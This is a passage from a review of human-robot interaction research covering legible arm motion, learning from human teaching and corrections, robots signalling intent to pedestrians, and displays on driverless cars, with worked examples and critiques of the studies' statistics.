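They prove this with nine imaginary demonstrations, three with goal A and six with goal B. The same ambiguous action makes up one of the demonstrations with goal A and two of those with goal B. An accurate model therefore predicts the action a third of the time for either goal, and a robot that considers the goals equally likely learns nothing from seeing it. A less accurate model that raises its prediction for goal B to two-thirds makes the robot 67% sure of B. This is the right level of confidence, since B is the goal in two of the three cases where the action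 occurs. The example works because the robot underestimated how common goal B was, expecting it in half the demonstrations instead of two-thirds, and the model's error offset this. It proves that better prediction need not improve inference, but not that this happened with the tile walks.

The theory of Wang and colleagues offers little reassurance here. Its proof covers only slight differences between the two sides' assumptions, and a person who isn't teaching at all differs from the pragmatic robot's model by more than that. Wang and colleagues also count cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and Fisac's method among the models that stop after a step or two of reasoning, which they consider more fragile.

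The people in Ho's experiment thought they were teaching another person, and they might have taught a robot differently. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach, instead of building ever more assumptions about the teacher into them. A robot could make teaching easier by showing the person what it is about to do or what it has learned so far.

### Corrections to a moving arm

If people can see early where a robot is heading, they should be able to correct it sooner and more accurately. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* with 60 people, who each supervised a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. Participants could take hold of the arm and guide it whenever they thought it was about to make a mistake.

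The researchers set the arm to succeed in either 25% or 75% of its 64 attempts. Its movements were predictable, legible, or illegible. In the illegible condition, it headed for a wrong target first. Ten people saw each of the six combinations. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded. In fact, its movements followed a fixed plan, and everyone received the maximum payment.

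| | Robot planning to succeed 25% of the time | Robot planning to succeed 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that people failed to correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Correct movements that people interrupted | 2.0% | 9.8% |

People let more of the worse robot's mistakes pass. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought people would trust the better robot. They suggest that people held the better robot to a higher standard and gave the worse one the benefit of the doubt. People probably weren't just tired from correcting the worse robot so often, because they missed more corrections in the first half of the experiment than in the second.

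Legible motion did not significantly affect how accurately people judged whether a correction was necessary, and the study found no evidence that it made them step in earlier. People corrected the better robot after an average of 13.6 seconds when the arm moved legibly and 13.5 seconds when it moved predictably. For the worse robot, the averages were 14.8 and 14.3 seconds. With only ten people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The timing analysis also treated about 1,950 corrections as independent, although many came from the same person, which makes its results look more certain than they are.

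A robot that learns from corrections also has to decide what it means when nobody intervenes. The percentages in the table imply that about a quarter of the movements people left alone were mistakes when the robot was poor, compared with about 1% when it was good. The paper instead gives 4% for the poor robot and 7% for the good one, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. It advises designers to be more cautious about treating silence as approval when the robot is good, but the table suggests that this caution matters more when the robot is poor.

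### Telling the teacher what is missing

Even a perfectly legible movement shows only where the arm is going this time, but the teacher may need to know what the robot has failed to learn. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, compared three ways for a robot to ask for more demonstrations of how to carry a mug. The robot could ask without giving any guidance, first perform the movement it had learned, or say what it was unsure about, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop".

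Their method looks for aspects of the task that vary widely between demonstrations. If someone always keeps the mug upright but moves it past the laptop at widely varying distances, either the distance doesn't matter to her or she wasn't paying attention to it. The robot can't tell which from the demonstrations alone, so it asks for new ones that take the distance into account. It then gives more weight to the new demonstrations when learning about the laptop, and to the old ones when learning about everything else.

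Twelve people tried all three versions with a real robot arm. The researchers chose the missing aspect themselves, so the robot always named it correctly. Naming it improved the learned behaviour by 0.021 on a scale where 1 is the full range from the worst to the best test movement. The behaviour became slightly worse after unguided requests (−0.018) and after the robot performed the learned movement (−0.016). People who had watched the movement often misidentified what was wrong with it.

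The improvement depended on the weighting. Without it, the demonstrations that followed the robot's sentence also made the behaviour worse (−0.017). When all three versions used the same weighting, they no longer differed significantly. The sentence therefore helped largely because it let the robot know what the person would be attending to. Milli and Dragan's pragmatic robot lacked this knowledge, and Merker and colleagues' robot got it by asking. People did not find this version less tiring, and only five of the twelve preferred it.

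A learner can also report what it already knows. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, explain why the teacher's knowledge of the learner matters. When a learner chooses its own yes-or-no question, it can expect at most one bit of information from the answer, enough to rule out half of the possibilities. A teacher who knows the answer can pick an example that rules out three-quarters of them, which provides two bits. But if the learner has already ruled those possibilities out, the example adds no information.

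In their simulations, a learner that asked its own questions needed about 1.6 rounds for each dimension of the reward function. It needed 0.8 with teachers who always knew what it had learned, and 1.1 when four teachers took turns without seeing each other's lessons. With those four teachers, it needed only about 0.95 when it modeled each teacher's beliefs and chose a statement to correct them.

They then asked 101 people to teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Each person took turns with a simulated teacher whose lessons they could not see. The robot ended up closer to the true preferences when it corrected the person's beliefs about what it knew than when it said nothing or summarised what it believed. The effects were small, at 0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations of the differences between conditions. When the researchers counted only the improvement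 during people's own turns, corrections still helped more than silence, but not significantly more than summaries.

Some teachers misjudge a learner even when they have seen every lesson. They may, for instance, keep giving examples that resemble the rule they have in mind without ruling out the alternatives. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) built a learner that looks for signs of this while a person teaches it to sort cards. If the person seems to think it has grasped a rule about shape, it can reply that the rule might still be about how the shapes are filled. In an analysis of 30 people's lessons, this learner's feedback led them to choose more informative cards, and their ratings suggest they also found it more useful.

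## A robot arm fetching cups for a human partner

When a person and a robot share a job and the robot has the plan, the person has to work out what the robot intends. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues studied this with an imitation coffee shop in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015). A robot arm reaches for one of several coloured cups, and a person collects the tea ingredients that go with that colour. She can't start until she knows which cup the robot is reaching for.

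The researchers had a program that made a robot's movements easier to read, but they had tested it only on people watching videos. They wanted to know whether it would help someone who had her own work to do.

### Three ways to reach for a cup

Dragan and colleagues compared three kinds of movement. One, functional motion, reaches the goal without hitting anything, which is all that most planning software is designed to do. The planner picks arm positions at random and links each one to the nearest position it has already reached, if the path between them is clear. It repeats this until a chain of positions leads to the cup, then shortens the chain. The arm reaches the cup, but it may twist and turn on the way and seem to be heading for the wrong cup until the last moment.

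The planner produces predictable motion by choosing the most efficient path, which is the one people expect. To produce legible motion, it leaves that path when the cups are close together, so that the partner can tell sooner which cup the robot is reaching for.

### Calculating what the watcher will think

The robot needs a measure of efficiency before it can plan either kind of path. Dragan and colleagues use

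C[ξ] = ½ ∫ |ξ′(t)|² dt

ξ is the path and ξ′(t) is the velocity at time t. The integral adds up the squared speed over the movement. If the duration is fixed, a longer path requires higher speeds, which makes the integral larger. With nothing in the way, the integral is smallest when the arm moves straight to the cup at a steady speed.

For legible motion, the robot also needs an observer model. Suppose the hand started at S and has now reached Q. The model gives each possible goal G the probability

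P(G | ξ from S to Q) = (1/Z) × [exp(−C[ξ from S to Q] − V_G(Q)) ÷ exp(−V_G(S))] × P(G)

V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of a path from the hand's current position, Q, to G, and V_G(S) is the lowest cost from the start, S. P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and Z scales the probabilities so they add up to one. The fraction compares going to G through Q with taking the lowest-cost path from S.

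Dragan and Srinivasa derive this formula from Bayes' rule:

1. They assume that a path becomes exponentially less likely, in the watcher's eyes, as its cost rises.
2. They take all the paths from S to G, weight them by how likely they are, and ask what share begins with the movement seen so far.
3. Adding up every possible path would take too long, so they estimate each total from the cheapest path alone.

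In an invented example, two cups are equally likely goals and have the same cost to reach from the start, so P(G) and V_G(S) don't affect the comparison. The cost of the movement so far also cancels out, because it is the same whichever cup is the goal, so only the remaining costs matter. The table compares two ways of reaching for cup A, partway through the movement.

| Path | Remaining cost to cup A | Remaining cost to cup B | Probability of cup A |
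|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4.0 | 4.4 | 60% |
| Bent away from cup B | 4.2 | 6.2 | 88% |

If the robot takes the direct path, the watcher's probability that it wants cup A is exp(−4.0) ÷ [exp(−4.0) + exp(−4.4)], or about 0.60. The bent path leaves the hand in a slightly worse position to reach cup A and a much worse position to reach cup B. A robot that wanted B would be very unlikely to take that path, so the watcher can be fairly sure it wants A.

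The planner then scores the whole movement, giving more weight to the beginning:

legibility = ∫ P(correct goal | ξ up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be, for example, the time left until the movement ends. Suppose the planner checks the watcher's belief at three moments, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. If the direct path makes her 60%, 75% and 95% sure, it scores 71%. A bent path that makes her 88%, 95% and 99% sure scores 92%. Nearly all the difference comes from the first two moments, since any path reveals the cup in the end.

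To find a legible path, the planner starts with the predictable one and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score. The resulting paths swing away from the other cup, although nobody programmed the planner to exaggerate. People similarly lift their hands higher or lower to show a partner where they are reaching. The swing is larger when the cups are closer together. If the arm is reaching for the middle cup of three, a swing to either side would suggest one of the outer cups, so the straight path is also the most legible.

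### Four orders of tea

Eighteen people aged 18 to 61 made four tea orders with a two-armed robot, once with each of three kinds of motion. The researchers varied the order of the motions and told participants only that they were testing three "programs" for the robot. Everyone first had a practice round in which the robot moved predictably.

The robot fetched the two front cups first and then the two back ones. Participants knew this, so they had to guess only the first and third orders. The third was harder to guess because the back cups were closer together than the front ones and farther from the robot. The researchers measured coordination time from the start of the robot's movement until the participant named the right colour or reached for the right ingredients.

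At the third order, coordination time was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. Coordination took longest with functional motion. At the first order, with the cups far apart, legible and predictable motion worked equally well.

Legible motion did not clearly shorten the whole job. From the start of the robot's movement until the last ingredient reached the tray, the average difference in time between legible and predictable motion was not statistically significant (p = .27). Video recordings showed that some people guessed the cup early, then looked back at the robot to make sure and lost time collecting the ingredients. Still, 15 of the 18 participants finished sooner with legible motion. If the motion made no difference, a split this uneven would occur in fewer than one in a hundred studies of this size. The figures in the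 paper suggest that its test did not pair each person's times, which can hide a small but consistent gain. Legible motion probably saved most people a little time overall.

Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible motion. It scored significantly higher than predictable motion on a combined measure of which program was fastest, easiest and most liked. It also tended to score higher on separate ratings such as fluency, trust and safety, but those differences were not significant.

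People minded the functional motion less than the researchers had expected. The researchers thought participants would wait for the erratic arm to stop, but most kept working while it moved. Participants mainly complained that they couldn't tell where it was going. Some still read intentions into its random path. One thought the robot was searching for a cup, and another felt tricked.

The comparison with functional motion is unfair, though. The random planner gives a different path each time, so the researchers generated a small set for each reach and used the least legible one. Their results therefore show how badly functional motion can work rather than how well it usually does. The comparison between predictable and legible motion doesn't have this problem, but it rests on 18 people and one pair of cups. The cups also came in the same order in all three test rounds. One man noticed this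 and was right almost instantly in his last round, which used the functional motion.

All three motions also took the same time, so none could reveal the cup sooner just by being faster, but this hid any extra time the longer, bent path might have needed. Readable motion does not help in every task. When people later supervised a robot putting shapes into holes, legible motion did not clearly help them correct it sooner.

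### Why the odd path seemed natural

Participants tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the efficient one, even though the efficient path should have been more predictable by definition and they had practised with it. People who found a motion easy to read also said they would have expected it (the correlation between the two ratings was 0.91). Some called the bent path direct or efficient, and some complained that the direct path was inefficient or wrongly said that it went towards the other cup first.

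Dragan and colleagues think that participants rationalised. When a task depends on guessing the cup, the movement that makes guessing easy feels natural, so people conclude that they would have expected it. The researchers tested this online with 16 people who had nothing to guess. These participants saw a movement from the practice round and imagined how the robot would reach for the cup in the test. They then watched both movements and chose the one closer to what they had imagined. They chose the predictable motion about 70% of the time.

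This supports the explanation, but the setup had also changed in other ways, because these people were watching videos and had formed an expectation before they saw the movements. The sample is also smaller than the result suggests. The reported p-value of .0251 fits 22 out of 32 choices, so each person probably chose twice and the test counted the two answers as independent.

The earlier experiments by Dragan and Srinivasa show another difficulty in deciding what is predictable. They recruited 432 people online, who watched a moving dot, a robot called HERB or a person reach for one of two objects. The direct path matched viewers' expectations better for the dot and the person, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would move, they got five different answers. One thought its big hand would knock over the other object, and another thought it could move only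 one joint at a time. The planner's measure of efficiency matched none of these expectations very well. To be predictable, a robot may therefore have to learn what each partner thinks it can do.

Other viewers stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa scored correct answers higher the earlier they came and gave wrong answers zero. Legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. The advantage was statistically significant but small, and weakest for the human figure. The researchers suggest that viewers have firm expectations of how people move and lose confidence when a person's movement differs even slightly from those expectations.

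### How much exaggeration is too much

The legibility formula never penalises a strange path, because the cost of the movement so far cancels out. In the example with the two cups, the hand might swing so far out that the remaining costs were 9 to cup A and 13 to cup B. According to the formula, the watcher would then be 98% sure of A, but a real watcher might wonder whether the robot was broken. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that in a simple case with two goals, the planner can always raise the legibility score by exaggerating more.

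They therefore add a limit:

C[ξ] ≤ β

The planner may make the path as legible as possible, provided the total cost stays at or below β. The researchers call this permitted range a trust region because it is the only range where they trust the formula to describe what people think.

To find out where the limit should be, the researchers made seven videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals. One showed the predictable path, and the other six used values of β that doubled at each step from 10 to 320. In 297 usable responses, legibility rose until β reached 40, then levelled off. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, it did not fall significantly even at 320. But people who saw the most exaggerated path tended to answer either almost immediately or at the end, which suggested that the middle of the movement was confusing.

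A follow-up tested this with 90 people, who saw only the first half of the movement, then guessed the goal and rated their confidence. A combined measure of confidence and accuracy was higher for the path at 40 than for the predictable path or the path at 320. At 320, people were also more likely to think the dot was going to neither goal. The observer model can't represent this possibility because it divides all the probability among the goals on its list.

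The evidence for a limit therefore comes from the follow-up rather than the main experiment. The best value, 40, applies to a single dot on a screen. It would change with the scene, the robot and the person watching, and Dragan and Srinivasa list finding it as an unsolved problem.

### Which formula best matches people's guesses

Other researchers have since proposed their own ways to score legibility, usually testing a new planner against one older one. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, compared ten methods. They designed a set of arm movements by hand, asked people to guess the target from part or all of each movement, and calculated what each method predicted. A good method should give high scores to the movements that people read correctly.

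In the first test, 640 people watched clips of a real robot arm reaching for one of three objects. The clips showed eight movements, each cut off at four different points. Most methods agreed only moderately with people's guesses, with rank correlations of around 0.5, where 1 means that a method ranked the clips in the same order as people did. These correlations may overstate how well the methods work. People guess better when they have seen more of a movement, so a method can do fairly well if its score just improves as the hand gets closer to the target.

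The methods from reinforcement learning had negative correlations for a similar reason. Their scores include a penalty for path length that grows as the movement goes on, while people get better at guessing.

In the second test, 102 people saw the first half of two simulated movements from one of three angles. The angle affected how well they guessed, but only two of the ten methods take it into account. Dragan's formula did about as well as the others in the first test, but here its correlation was negative because it rated the straighter movement higher and people did not. This is weak evidence against the formula, because with only two movements, one wrong ranking is enough to reverse the sign. The effect of the angle is more worrying for designers, because a swing to the right that is obvious from in front of the robot may be almost invisible from the side.

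Wallkotter and colleagues recommend a method by Bodden and colleagues that uses the direction of the hand's movement. One other method agreed better with people, but it calculates its score from people's guesses, so it takes as much work as asking them. The researchers did not tune any of the methods to their task, which might have improved some of them.

### A crowded table

Most of these tests used two to four objects in plain view. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) tested Bodden's planner, which did best in the 2022 comparison, on a table with 20 objects. They compared it with their own planner, which treats the target as a magnet that attracts the hand and every other object as one that repels it. How strongly an object repels the hand depends on how close it is to the straight path and how cluttered the table is.

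To measure clutter, they compare the objects' positions with an even spread:

ξ = e^(−D)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which also appeared in Alice's training. (This ξ is a number, not the path in Dragan's formulas.) An even spread scores 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the objects bunch together. A simple table with five objects in a row scored 1.0, and the cluttered table scored 0.06.

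Forty people watched two real robots reach for objects on these tables. Each time an arm stopped along the way, they ranked the five objects they thought it was most likely to pick up. With both planners, their guesses were much less accurate on the cluttered table. The planners did about equally well on the simple table, but on the cluttered one, people's top-ranked guesses were closer to the target with the new planner, especially early in the movement.

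Some of the drop has little to do with the robot's movement. A random guess is right one time in five with five objects and one time in 20 with 20. The researchers also measured how far a wrong guess was from the target, and a full table leaves more room for large errors. Comparing the two planners avoids this problem because both faced the same table. The comparison shows that a planner that works on a simple table won't necessarily work on a crowded one. The new planner still needed work, since many people found its sharp turns confusing. Some disliked the way Bodden's planner hovered above the objects before dropping down.

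In *Investigating Non-Verbal Cues in Cluttered Environments*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) had 44 participants work in pairs at a cluttered table without speaking. When asked afterwards what had made their partner readable, 72% mentioned timing, 54% direction and 45% speed. Many pairs had settled into taking turns, with one person reaching while the other waited. Taking turns avoids collisions without either person having to work out exactly what the other wants.

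Several participants said that they couldn't identify the exact object but could quickly tell which group of objects their partner was reaching for. That was enough to keep out of the way, but it wouldn't be enough in the tea task if the cups in a group had different colours. A robot at a crowded table may therefore need to show only which region it is reaching into when its partner just has to stay out of the way, and exaggerate its movements more when the exact object matters.

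### A dial for clarity

If a partner sometimes needs a clear signal and sometimes hardly any, a planner should be able to produce both. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner with a setting that runs from −1 for the most ambiguous path to 1 for the most legible. A diffusion model is a program that learns to turn random noise into examples like those in its training data. This one learned from curved paths that the researchers had ranked by how strongly each position pointed to the right goal, with early positions counting more. It generates a path at the chosen setting, and a second model turns the path into arm movements.

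The researchers tested their planner in simulation, with an arm that had to reach one of two blocks. One of their measures adds up the hand's squared distance from the wrong block, giving more weight to the start of the movement, so a higher score means a clearer path. For the red block, an ordinary diffusion planner scored 3.05. Their planner scored 3.88 at its clearest setting, about the same as an earlier legible planner (3.85) and close to the clearest path in the training data (3.94). It always reached the block, and turning the setting up made the paths steadily clearer by the researchers' own measure.

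No person watched these movements, so the scores don't show whether anyone would guess the block sooner. A path also scores higher the farther it stays from the wrong block, even if it becomes too strange, a problem Dragan and Srinivasa's limit was meant to solve. The training curves stay within fixed bounds, so the arm can't exaggerate endlessly, but the researchers did not test at what point people's confidence would start to fall.

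A robot could use the lower half of the dial to hide its goal from a rival, as Alice does with a negative β. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) extends both legible and goal-hiding planning to several observers, which matters when a partner and a rival are watching the same arm.

### Moving to change a partner's mind

In the tea task, the robot fetched the same cup whatever its partner did. Bo, Bejarano and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Proactivity*, built a robot that moves in order to change what its partner does. A person starts five metres away and walks towards one of four places to hand over an object, and the robot, a humanoid torso on wheels, comes to meet them.

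The robot predicts which place the person is heading for and also works out which place is closest to itself. If the two differ, it aims between them:

robot's target = γ × place closest to the robot + (1 − γ) × person's predicted place

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how closely the two routes align with the straight line between the person and the robot. A higher γ moves the robot closer to the place it prefers, so that the person might notice and change course. If the person keeps going elsewhere, the robot may slow down and ask them to choose.

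Thirty people tried this robot and two others, one that followed their current position and one that followed their predicted position. Bo and colleagues report that in 54% of cases with this robot, people who had started towards an outer place switched to an inner one, closer to the robot, without the robot saying anything. In 30% the robot gave way and went to the person's predicted place, and in 16% it asked. People rated this robot highest for proposing good solutions and noticed that it influenced their decisions. Trials with it took 8.3 seconds longer on average, but people did not rate its speed any lower.

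The 54% figure is less certain than it looks because the researchers grouped people's paths only in the trials with this robot, so we don't know how often people would have curved inwards anyway. Someone walking around one of the obstacles between the places could also seem to be changing their mind. The robot's path was not especially legible in Dragan's sense either, since aiming between two goals makes it harder to tell which one the robot is heading for. One participant thought at first that the robot was going to the wrong place and only later realised that it was guiding them.

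A robot's movement can inform people or steer them, depending on what it means. When the arm in the tea task swung to the right, its partner learned of a decision already made. The wheeled robot's destination was still open, and it often gave way, so its movement was more like a suggestion. Bo and colleagues say they want to influence people's choices. There is nothing wrong with that between partners, since the robot did prefer the closer place, people could see where it was going, and they were free to ignore it.

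A robot's movement toward a handover place can't easily show whether the robot merely prefers that place or will go there whatever the person does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that handing over the cup at the person's chosen place is worth 10 points to the team. The robot's preferred place is worth 8, plus 1 for the shorter trip, and a missed handover is worth nothing. The team does best if the robot goes to the person's place. But if the robot's movement makes her think it won't, she will sensibly switch to avoid a missed handover, and the team will get only 9 points even though the robot was never committed to its own place.

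The robot also judges what is best without knowing why she chose her place. It prefers the place closest to itself, which may not be best for both of them, and the longer trials are a reason to doubt that the team gained. Asking her aloud avoids the misunderstanding because it lets her know that she has a choice. The question takes time, but without it she has to spend time guessing why the robot is heading somewhere else.

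Other designs use the same ideas but put less pressure on the person's decision. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a person steers an arm towards one of two boxes with a game controller, and the arm moves to show which box it predicts the person wants. The person still chooses the box and can correct a wrong guess. Tung, Luebbers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Human Legibility in Collaborative Robot Tasks through Augmented Reality*, let the person choose the goal but restrict how she reaches it. Their program rearranges the objects on the table and shows virtual barriers in a headset, so that her movements reveal her target to the robot sooner. It predicts her target with Dragan's formula, which the arm in the tea task used to predict what its partner would think.

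## Robots and driverless cars among passers-by

Unlike the people who had agreed to share a job with these robot arms, someone who meets a delivery robot in a corridor mostly wants to get past it. Neither side gains from a collision, but each gets through sooner if the other waits, so k, each side's share in the other's gain, is above 0 but well below 1. A passer-by also knows less about the robot than a partner would. She may see it for only a few seconds, she hasn't practised with it, and nobody has told her what its lights mean.

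### Movement, lights and words

A robot can signal its next move by leaning before it turns, flashing a light, displaying text, speaking, or projecting its path onto the floor. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared the first four on a four-legged robot called Spot. They filmed it at a pedestrian crossing, turning, passing someone and setting off, and added different signals to the same path. Online, 210 people each watched ten clips of about ten seconds and picked from six options what they thought the robot would do next.

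| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body movement | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
| Text | 88% |

People learned almost nothing from the robot's path alone, as their accuracy was close to the 17% expected from random guessing. Body movement tripled their accuracy. The robot leaned or moved a limb towards the side it was about to turn to, and bowed, crouched or sat down to let someone pass. Yet people were less confident after seeing these movements than after seeing no signal (4.2 against 4.7 on a seven-point scale), while text and speech raised their confidence above 5.5. People who understand a bow correctly but aren't sure of it may still wait.

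The test favoured words, since the robot's sign read "TURNING LEFT" and one of the answers was "Turn Left". The researchers also enlarged the display in the videos but had not optimised the body movements. Participants did not have to cope with street noise or a foreign language, and the researchers warn that online videos may overestimate how well explicit signals work.

Adding a second signal that agreed with text or speech did not make people more accurate. When two signals disagreed, as when the sign indicated a right turn but the body turned left, people were no less confident than with no signal. A contradiction ought to make passers-by wary, so this result is a reason to keep a robot's signals consistent.

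Words and gestures also worked better than lights when people met a robot in person. Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, gave a wheeled robot two ways to communicate, a strip of coloured lights on its base and a small humanoid robot on top that could speak, point and turn its head. Ninety-seven people judged videos online, and 139 visitors watched the real robot at a science museum in Munich. The table combines both groups.

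| Message | Understood from speech, gaze and gestures | Understood from lights |
|---|---|---|
| The robot wants attention | 85% | 39% |
| The robot is about to turn | 77% | 33% |
| Something has gone wrong | 91% | 77% |

On average, people understood 65% of the messages online but only 35% in the museum, and understanding fell most for the lights. Museum visitors saw the robot in person, but they also watched in groups of 5 to 30, from different angles, and couldn't replay the messages as online viewers could. Passers-by can't replay them either, so the museum figure is probably the better guide for designers. It may even be too high, because the researchers had asked the visitors to pay attention.

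Schreiter and colleagues conclude that lights are "equally effective" for simple messages such as errors, but speech and gestures did better in their own test, by 91% to 77%. The lights have more support from a fourth message, used when something blocked the robot's way. In that case, 77% of people took the robot's red light to mean an error, compared with 54% when the humanoid spoke and pointed and 28% when it only gestured. But the speaking robot was asking people to clear the path, so someone who answered that it wanted attention was not far wrong.

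The turning light imitated a car's indicator, but only a third of people recognised it away from the road. To be counted, they only had to say that the robot would turn, not which way. Someone facing the robot can also confuse its left with their own. A projected path avoids this problem because it marks the floor the robot is about to cross, but neither study tested one.

Neither study measured how quickly people understood. Speed matters because a spoken sentence takes a second or two, and by then the machine and the passer-by may have met.

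### Showing who goes first

When two paths cross, the passer-by needs to know above all whether the robot will let her go first. Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018), in *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, built a robot that could show this by slowing down and also by sending a message. Its program repeats four steps:

1. It estimates how strongly the person believes that the robot will give way, based on how both have moved and on any message so far.
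2. It predicts her path, using a reward function learned from recorded walks.
3. It compares possible movements and messages by how well they would get both sides across.
4. It carries out the first step of the best plan.

Each message carries a penalty, to stop the robot from sending too many. Suppose a misunderstanding loses 4 points and a message loses 1. If half of such encounters would go wrong without a message, and a message would reduce this to one in twenty, sending it saves 1.8 points on average, which is more than the penalty. If only one in ten would go wrong without a message, sending one saves just 0.2 points, so the robot does better to stay silent. In simulation, the robot sent messages only when it was unclear who would reach the crossing point first.

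Twelve people aged 23 to 33 then walked across the path of a real robot. They wore a small motor that gave one long vibration if the robot was going to go first and three short ones if it was going to give way. Everyone made 20 crossings with each of three versions of the robot, and the researchers analysed the last ten.

| | Avoids collisions only | Plans its movement around the person | Also sends vibrations |
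|---|---|---|---|
| Person passed in front when the robot gave way | 33% | 72% | 94% |
| Person passed in front when the robot meant to go first | 55% | 50% | 11% |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 6.6 |

The robot that only avoided collisions didn't slow down until it was very close, so people thought it had no intention of giving way. The second version slowed earlier, although nobody had programmed it to be legible. Its model predicted that people would walk on if they saw it slow down early, which saved time for both.

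Movement alone worked much less well when the robot meant to go first. A robot that keeps up its speed may be claiming priority or may not have started to brake yet, and people passed in front of it half the time. Adding the vibration removed this doubt. Che and colleagues report no significant difference between movement alone and movement with the vibration when the robot gave way.

Knowing the robot's intention shortened people's walks by only 37 centimetres at most, on a route of less than seven metres. The main gain was in avoiding misunderstandings. That gain depended on a convention that the researchers had taught everyone beforehand, revealing the robot's intention after each of ten practice crossings. Real passers-by don't have this training or wear a vibrating motor. But unlike a light or a loudspeaker, a vibration reaches only the person it is meant for.

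### What a car's braking tells people, and what a display adds

A pedestrian at the kerb has to make the same judgement about a car, and she can do so largely from its speed. A driverless car 40 metres away, travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), can stop at the crossing either by braking gently at once or by holding its speed for two seconds and then braking twice as hard. After two seconds, it will have lost a quarter of its speed if it braked at once, but if it waited, it will still look like a car that won't stop.

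A car that brakes late reaches the crossing after 6 seconds, compared with 8 if it brakes early. Braking late is better if the pedestrian will wait for the car to stop either way. But if she sets off as soon as she sees the car slowing, she can be across the lane before a car that brakes early arrives, and that car may not have to stop at all. As with Che's robot, a movement that looks inefficient can save time for both sides when the other person responds to it.

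Braking doesn't always tell pedestrians whether a car will stop for them. A car may slow down for a parking space or a side street, and a change of speed is hard to see from straight ahead or in the dark. Engineers have therefore tried putting lights, symbols or text on the outside of driverless cars. They call these displays external human-machine interfaces, or eHMIs. Before the car visibly slows, a display can show that it is going to stop.

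*Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of how pedestrians cross in front of driverless lorries, summarises a 2021 experiment by Bindschädel and colleagues. Fifty-one people in Germany crossed a virtual road in front of driverless cars. They set off earlier and felt safer when the cars had displays. When only some of the cars had displays, people became more cautious about the cars without them.

This caution is partly reasonable. Suppose that half of all cars have a display, that every car gives way half the time, and that a display lights up only when its car is giving way. Out of 100 cars, 25 give way with a lit display. Only 25 of the 75 unlit cars give way, so a pedestrian who can't tell which cars have displays should expect an unlit car to give way one time in three. If no cars had displays, the chance would be one in two. Fitting displays to some cars therefore makes the others harder to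 trust, even though they behave as they did before.

A display also cannot single out one reader. Cohen's robot showed the words "PEDESTRIAN CROSSING", which could be a description, a warning to others or permission to walk. On a street, cyclists and other drivers may see the same display, and *eHMI for All* (2026) studies their reactions alongside those of pedestrians. Someone who reads the display as permission to walk may not be the person the car has stopped for.

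The problem is worse on roads with several lanes, which *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) examines. A car that stops in the near lane can show only what it will do itself, but a pedestrian may take its stop, or the word "walk" on its display, as a sign that the whole road is safe. In a 2021 experiment by Dommes and colleagues, also summarised in *Wait or cross?*, 30 younger and 30 older people in France crossed a virtual two-lane road. They tended to accept shorter gaps when a driverless car gave way in the near lane while ordinary cars were approaching in the far one. They may have read too much into the first car's behaviour, or they may have hurried because it was waiting for them. A display that states the car's own action, such as "stopping", at least gives no assurance about the other lane.

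People may also come to rely too much on a display. *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, a simulator study from 2020, examined how pedestrians develop trust in displays and misuse it. Ordinary experience may encourage overreliance. If displays wrongly announce a stop once in 10,000 times, someone who crosses ten roads a day has about a 70% chance of going a year without seeing one fail. By then she may have stopped checking whether cars are slowing down. If she keeps checking, a wrong display will probably only confuse her.

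Che's model of the person shows how a robot's movement should correct a false message. When the simulated robot falsely signalled that it would go first, the person's estimated belief that it would give way fell, then recovered as the robot slowed down. That error was harmless because the robot gave way after signalling that it wouldn't. If a car signals that it will stop but drives on, the pedestrian has to notice the contradiction before she steps out. Displays are therefore safest when they add an early signal to visible braking, and a car that can't detect a fault in its display should not depend on people believing the display.

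### If the car will always stop

Besides predicting what a driverless car will do, a pedestrian may want to know what she can make it do. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory to argue that pedestrians will be able to step out with impunity if driverless cars always avoid the risk of hitting them. This could make streets better for walking, but it could also slow the cars down so much that fewer people want to use them.

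An example with invented payoffs shows how the argument works. A pedestrian decides whether to step out in front of a moving car that still has room to stop.

| What happens | Pedestrian | Car's passengers |
|---|---|---|
| She waits and the car drives on | 1 | 2 |
| She steps out and the car stops | 2 | 1 |
| She steps out and the car doesn't stop | −1,000 | −500 |

If p is the probability that the car will stop, stepping out is worth 2p − 1,000 × (1 − p) to her, and waiting is worth 1. She does better to step out only when p is above 99.9%. Even a considerate human driver who stops 99 times in 100 leaves enough risk to keep her on the kerb. If a car is certain to stop, stepping out is worth 2, so she has no reason to wait.

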